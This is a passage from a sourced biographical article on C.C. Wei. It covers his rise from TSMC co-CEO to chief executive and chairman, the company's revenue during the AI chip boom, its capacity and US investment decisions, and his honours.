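Chang kept much of his authority after the change of title. Clarke (2013), in *Chang to Remain 'Ultimate Authority' at TSMC*, reported that Chang repeatedly told analysts he would be a "hands-on chairman". Under the terms in TSMC's *Resignation or Dismissal of Chairman, President, and Heads of Accounting, Finance*, the co-chief executives reported to him and performed whatever duties he gave them. Dempsey (2013), in *TSMC succession plan emphasizes stability*, pointed out that the chairman of a Taiwanese company is an executive with day-to-day involvement, and added that analysts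 in Asia were not very worried about TSMC having two chief executives because it had a clear hierarchy. As their superior, Chang could settle any disagreement between the two.

How Liu and Wei divided the work is less clear. Chang did not announce a division when he appointed them. *Mark Liu*, a biography on The Org, credits Liu with overseeing leading-edge technology development as co-CEO. TSMC's biography of Wei gives only his title for those years. Wei probably kept much of the customer work he had been doing since 2009. The arrangement lasted until Chang retired in June 2018, when Liu became chairman and Wei the sole chief executive.

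## Chief executive from 2018 and chairman from 2024

On 2 October 2017, Morris Chang announced that he would retire after the shareholders' meeting the following June, leave the board and take no further part in management. TSMC (2017) described the succession plan as "dual leadership", with Mark Liu as chairman and Wei as chief executive. All the other directors agreed to stand again and to support the plan. On 5 June 2018, the new board elected Liu as chairman and Wei as chief executive and vice chairman (TSMC, 2018).

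As co-chief executives, Liu and Wei had both reported to Chang. Wang (2017) wrote in the Taipei Times that under the new plan Wei would report to the board, not to Liu. Only the board could therefore settle a serious disagreement between them. Lu (2017) wrote in *Morris Chang of TSMC to Retire in June, 2018* that Liu would lead the board and make important decisions, while Wei would plan and carry out strategies to increase revenue.

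Those two jobs overlap a good deal, since most of a chipmaker's important decisions are about strategy. The formal ranks were clearer. TSMC's annual report for 2018 noted that the chairman was not an executive officer, which made Wei the company's highest-ranking manager. Chang, TSMC's founder, expected the pair to work well together because Wei made smart decisions and Liu reflected on every issue. He told reporters that the arrangement was probably his most important contribution to the company.

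### Wei succeeds Liu

The arrangement lasted six years. On 19 December 2023, TSMC (2023) announced that Liu would not seek another term and that the board's nominating committee recommended Wei as the next chairman. Any shareholder with at least 1% of the shares could nominate other candidates for the board between 2 and 11 April 2024, but none did. On 4 June, shareholders elected the board's ten nominees, and the new board unanimously elected Wei chairman and chief executive, according to TSMC (2024).

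Wei said that day that his first task as chairman was to spend more time on government relations, and that colleagues would share the chief executive's work, the Taiwanese financial news site Anue (2024) reported. This suggests that Liu had handled much of the company's contact with governments.

Wei is the first person other than TSMC's founder, Chang, to be chairman and chief executive at the same time. Chang had held both offices, most recently from 2009 to 2013, so AFP's *TSMC votes for chief executive CC Wei to also become chairman* (2024) is wrong to describe Wei as the first person to hold both.

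### The case for and against joining the offices

TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that it gave Wei both posts because the industry was changing quickly, and it expected the move to bring the board and the managers closer together and speed up decisions. This is a reasonable argument for a foundry, which has to build far ahead of its orders. TSMC also pointed out that seven of its ten directors were independent and that, of the other three, only Wei had a management job at the company.

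The main objection is that Wei now leads the board that supervises him. TSMC says the board's duties include evaluating managers' performance, dismissing officers if necessary and reviewing succession plans. The independent directors can outvote Wei, which is a real safeguard, but they rely heavily on managers for information and, as chairman, he convenes their meetings.

The two other directors also differ in how close their ties to TSMC are. One represents the National Development Fund, a government body that held 6.4% of the shares in early 2024. The other, F.C. Tseng, is a former president of the company and chairs its Chinese subsidiary.

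If Wei left, TSMC would have to find a new chairman and a new chief executive at once. The newsletter TechSoda (2026) questioned how well the company was preparing for his succession. The board approved twelve senior promotions in February and May 2026, bringing the number of executives at vice-president level and above to 28. TechSoda judged the twelve to be strong engineers but thought few had formal management training or much experience leading teams across cultures. All were Taiwanese and came from inside the company, while managers with more international backgrounds ran regional subsidiaries.

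Wei's own career is a partial answer to this. He is an engineer too, and he learned to manage on the job, although he had worked in Texas and Singapore before TSMC hired him. There is also at least one exception near the top: Kevin Zhang, a deputy co-chief operating officer who heads business development and global sales, came from Intel. Still, TSMC's own managers see some of the same problem. Y.J. Mii, one of the two co-chief operating officers, spoke about it at a forum in September 2026, according to *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026).

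TSMC's profits since 2024 don't settle whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive, because demand for AI chips would probably have raised profits a great deal with two people in those jobs too.

### Results before and during the AI boom

TSMC had revenue of NT$977 billion in 2017, the last full year before Wei became sole chief executive. The figures in the next table are from the accounts in TSMC's annual report for 2023. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips.

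| Year | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change | Gross margin | Net profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,070 | | 46.0% | 345 |
| 2020 | 1,339 | +25% | 53.1% | 518 |
| 2021 | 1,587 | +19% | 51.6% | 597 |
| 2022 | 2,264 | +43% | 59.6% | 1,017 |
| 2023 | 2,162 | −5% | 54.4% | 838 |

TSMC's revenue in 2022 was 2.3 times its 2017 level. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so the boom in generative AI explains very little of that growth. In 2023, revenue fell because customers were using up chips they had already bought. Orders for AI chips were rising quickly but were still too small to offset the decline.

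TSMC's revenue grew with the boom. It rose 30% to a record $90.1 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *C.C. Wei*. In 2025 it was about $122 billion, judging by TSMC's quarterly figures for 2026 and its forecast of about 44% growth that year.

郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, up 41% from a year earlier. The company had forecast at most $45.8 billion. In Taiwan dollars, revenue was NT$1.49 trillion, more than in all of 2020. Net profit rose 69% to a record NT$763 billion.

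High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue that quarter, and smartphones made up 21%. The growth rates in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, imply that high-performance computing supplied about four-fifths of the increase in revenue over the previous quarter. The category also includes non-AI processors, so AI's share is smaller, but AI clearly accounts for most of the recent growth.

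### Wei's decisions on capacity

On the 15 October 2026 call, Wei told analysts that demand for AI chips remained very strong as users moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks for them. He said that agents also need more general-purpose processors, and that the spread of open-source models would increase demand for advanced chips by making AI easier to adopt. TSMC had sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, and their findings were encouraging. It had almost 20 factories under construction. Wei was more cautious about consumer electronics, where higher component prices were affecting the market. 郑 reported that he also said supply was still far short of demand, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept asking for more.

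Wei shares the credit for meeting this demand, which he did not create. TSMC could take the orders because its process technology was already good enough, and Mii had led the research on the 16- to 3-nanometre generations, some of which began under Chang. The board must approve large investments, but Wei, as chief executive, is responsible for proposing how much to build, when to build it and on what terms to sell it.

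In January 2026, TSMC (2026) planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on factories and equipment that year. By October it had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 35% of the year's expected revenue. The risk is that AI demand falls before the new fabs fill up. Wei saw the cost of idle fabs when he ran TSMC's southern fabs during the 2001 slump.

Wei departed most clearly from past practice with the 3-nanometre process. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it was adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October Wei announced another in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. The company was also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Strong demand made this attractive, but TSMC was still choosing to invest heavily in the process after it had begun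 introducing a 2-nanometre successor.

Wei has been more cautious about new equipment. The latest lithography machines, known as High-NA EUV, collect extreme-ultraviolet light over a wider angle and can print finer patterns. TSMC plans to adopt them in 2030. When an analyst suggested that this would put the company behind competitors, Wei disagreed and said the technology would be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then.

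He also took a firm line on Terafab, a chipmaking project started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, and Wei was open to different forms of cooperation as long as TSMC operated the factory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the supply chain saw the call as an increasingly open assertion of the company's bargaining power. Her sources are anonymous, but Wei's remarks support their reading, as he told the analysts that TSMC had no intention of leaving business for others.

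Rivals had the same chance to profit from AI, but Fortune described TSMC as the only company able to make the most advanced chips at scale. This is good evidence that TSMC was better prepared, but weaker evidence that Wei deserves the credit, because Chang, Liu and the research and factory teams did much of the preparation.

### Building in the United States

When Wei became chairman, TSMC planned to invest $65 billion in the United States by 2030. In return, the US government would provide up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to Euroview, a magazine of the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan. In March 2025, Wei raised the planned investment by $100 billion to $165 billion.

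He did so while President Donald Trump was threatening tariffs to bring chipmaking to America. That week Wei met two presidents, presumably Trump and Taiwan's Lai Ching-te, to discuss the investment. He told Fortune that if someone had predicted this ten years earlier, "I would have thought they were joking." By then he was nine months into the job, and government relations had become as important as he had expected.

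Political pressure is hard to separate from commercial reasons here, because TSMC's largest AI customers are American. The company has continued to expand in the United States. Its first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. By the October 2026 call, TSMC had finished building the second and was installing equipment. It expected to start production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Wei also confirmed that TSMC was looking at sites outside Arizona and had sent a team to Texas.

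Chips cost more to make overseas. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, expected the new foreign fabs to lower its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026. On revenue of about $176 billion, that is roughly $3.5 billion. He expected the effect to grow to three or four points over the next few years, which would be $5 billion to $7 billion at the same revenue.

Most of the new construction is still in Taiwan. TSMC planned to build 13 factories there over the next few years to make and package advanced chips, and five or six in all other countries combined.

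### The June 2026 shareholders' meeting

Wei answered shareholders' questions on the American fabs, competitors, prices and a leak of 2-nanometre technology at a three-hour meeting on 4 June 2026, according to TechNews' *台積電股東常會 3 小時，魏哲家金句連發重點一次看* (2026). TSMC's share price had more than doubled in 2025 and cash dividends had risen by over 30%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026).

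Wei began by addressing a dispute over staff bonuses before anyone could ask about it. He said that TSMC's higher profits in a record year gave it a greater responsibility to society, which it had to balance against its employees' interests, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CEO says rising profits mean greater social responsibility, clarifies bonus considerations*.

A week earlier, Digitimes, Chen's publication, had reported Wei's promise that bonuses would grow by more than 30% in 2026 if the company's performance held up. If profit kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 69%, a 30% increase would still make bonuses a smaller share of profit, so the promise doesn't fully address the concern of employees who think their share shouldn't fall.

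### Present role

Wei remains chairman and chief executive. According to TSMC, the current board's term runs from 4 June 2024 to 3 June 2027. Two executive vice presidents, Y.P. Chyn and Y.J. Mii, serve under him as co-chief operating officers, the post Wei shared under Chang in 2012.

Chyn has been at TSMC since it opened in 1987 and manages all its fabs, in Taiwan and abroad. He previously helped improve yields at 28, 16 and 7 nanometres. Mii joined from IBM in 1994 as a manager at one of the fabs and moved to research and development in 2001. Their combined experience in manufacturing and research leaves Wei more time for customers and governments.

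### Honours

Wei chaired the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association from 2017 to 2019, which was a working post as well as a mark of standing. His main honours are these:

| Honour | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate of the Industrial Technology Research Institute, Taiwan | By February 2024 | TSMC's biographies give none |
| Wilbur Cross Medal, Yale | Named for 2022, received in October 2023 | Technological innovation, including the miniaturisation of integrated circuits, and leadership in the industry |
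| Honorary doctorate, NYCU | February 2024 | His career, including the 0.13-micron yield work |
| Fortune's list of the most powerful people in business | 2024 and 2025 | Leading TSMC through the AI boom |

Wei received Yale's Wilbur Cross Medal once, although sources give two dates for it. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Alumni named Wilbur Cross medalists* (2022) listed him among that year's four recipients and dated the ceremony 10 October 2022. Columbia University's *Professor Gooding-Williams honored with 2023 Wilbur Cross Medal* (2023) listed him among the 2023 recipients, with almost the same citation. He probably could not attend the 2022 ceremony.

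Of these honours, only the Yale medal has a citation that clearly covers his engineering as well as his leadership. His place on Fortune's list depends largely on the importance of the company he runs.
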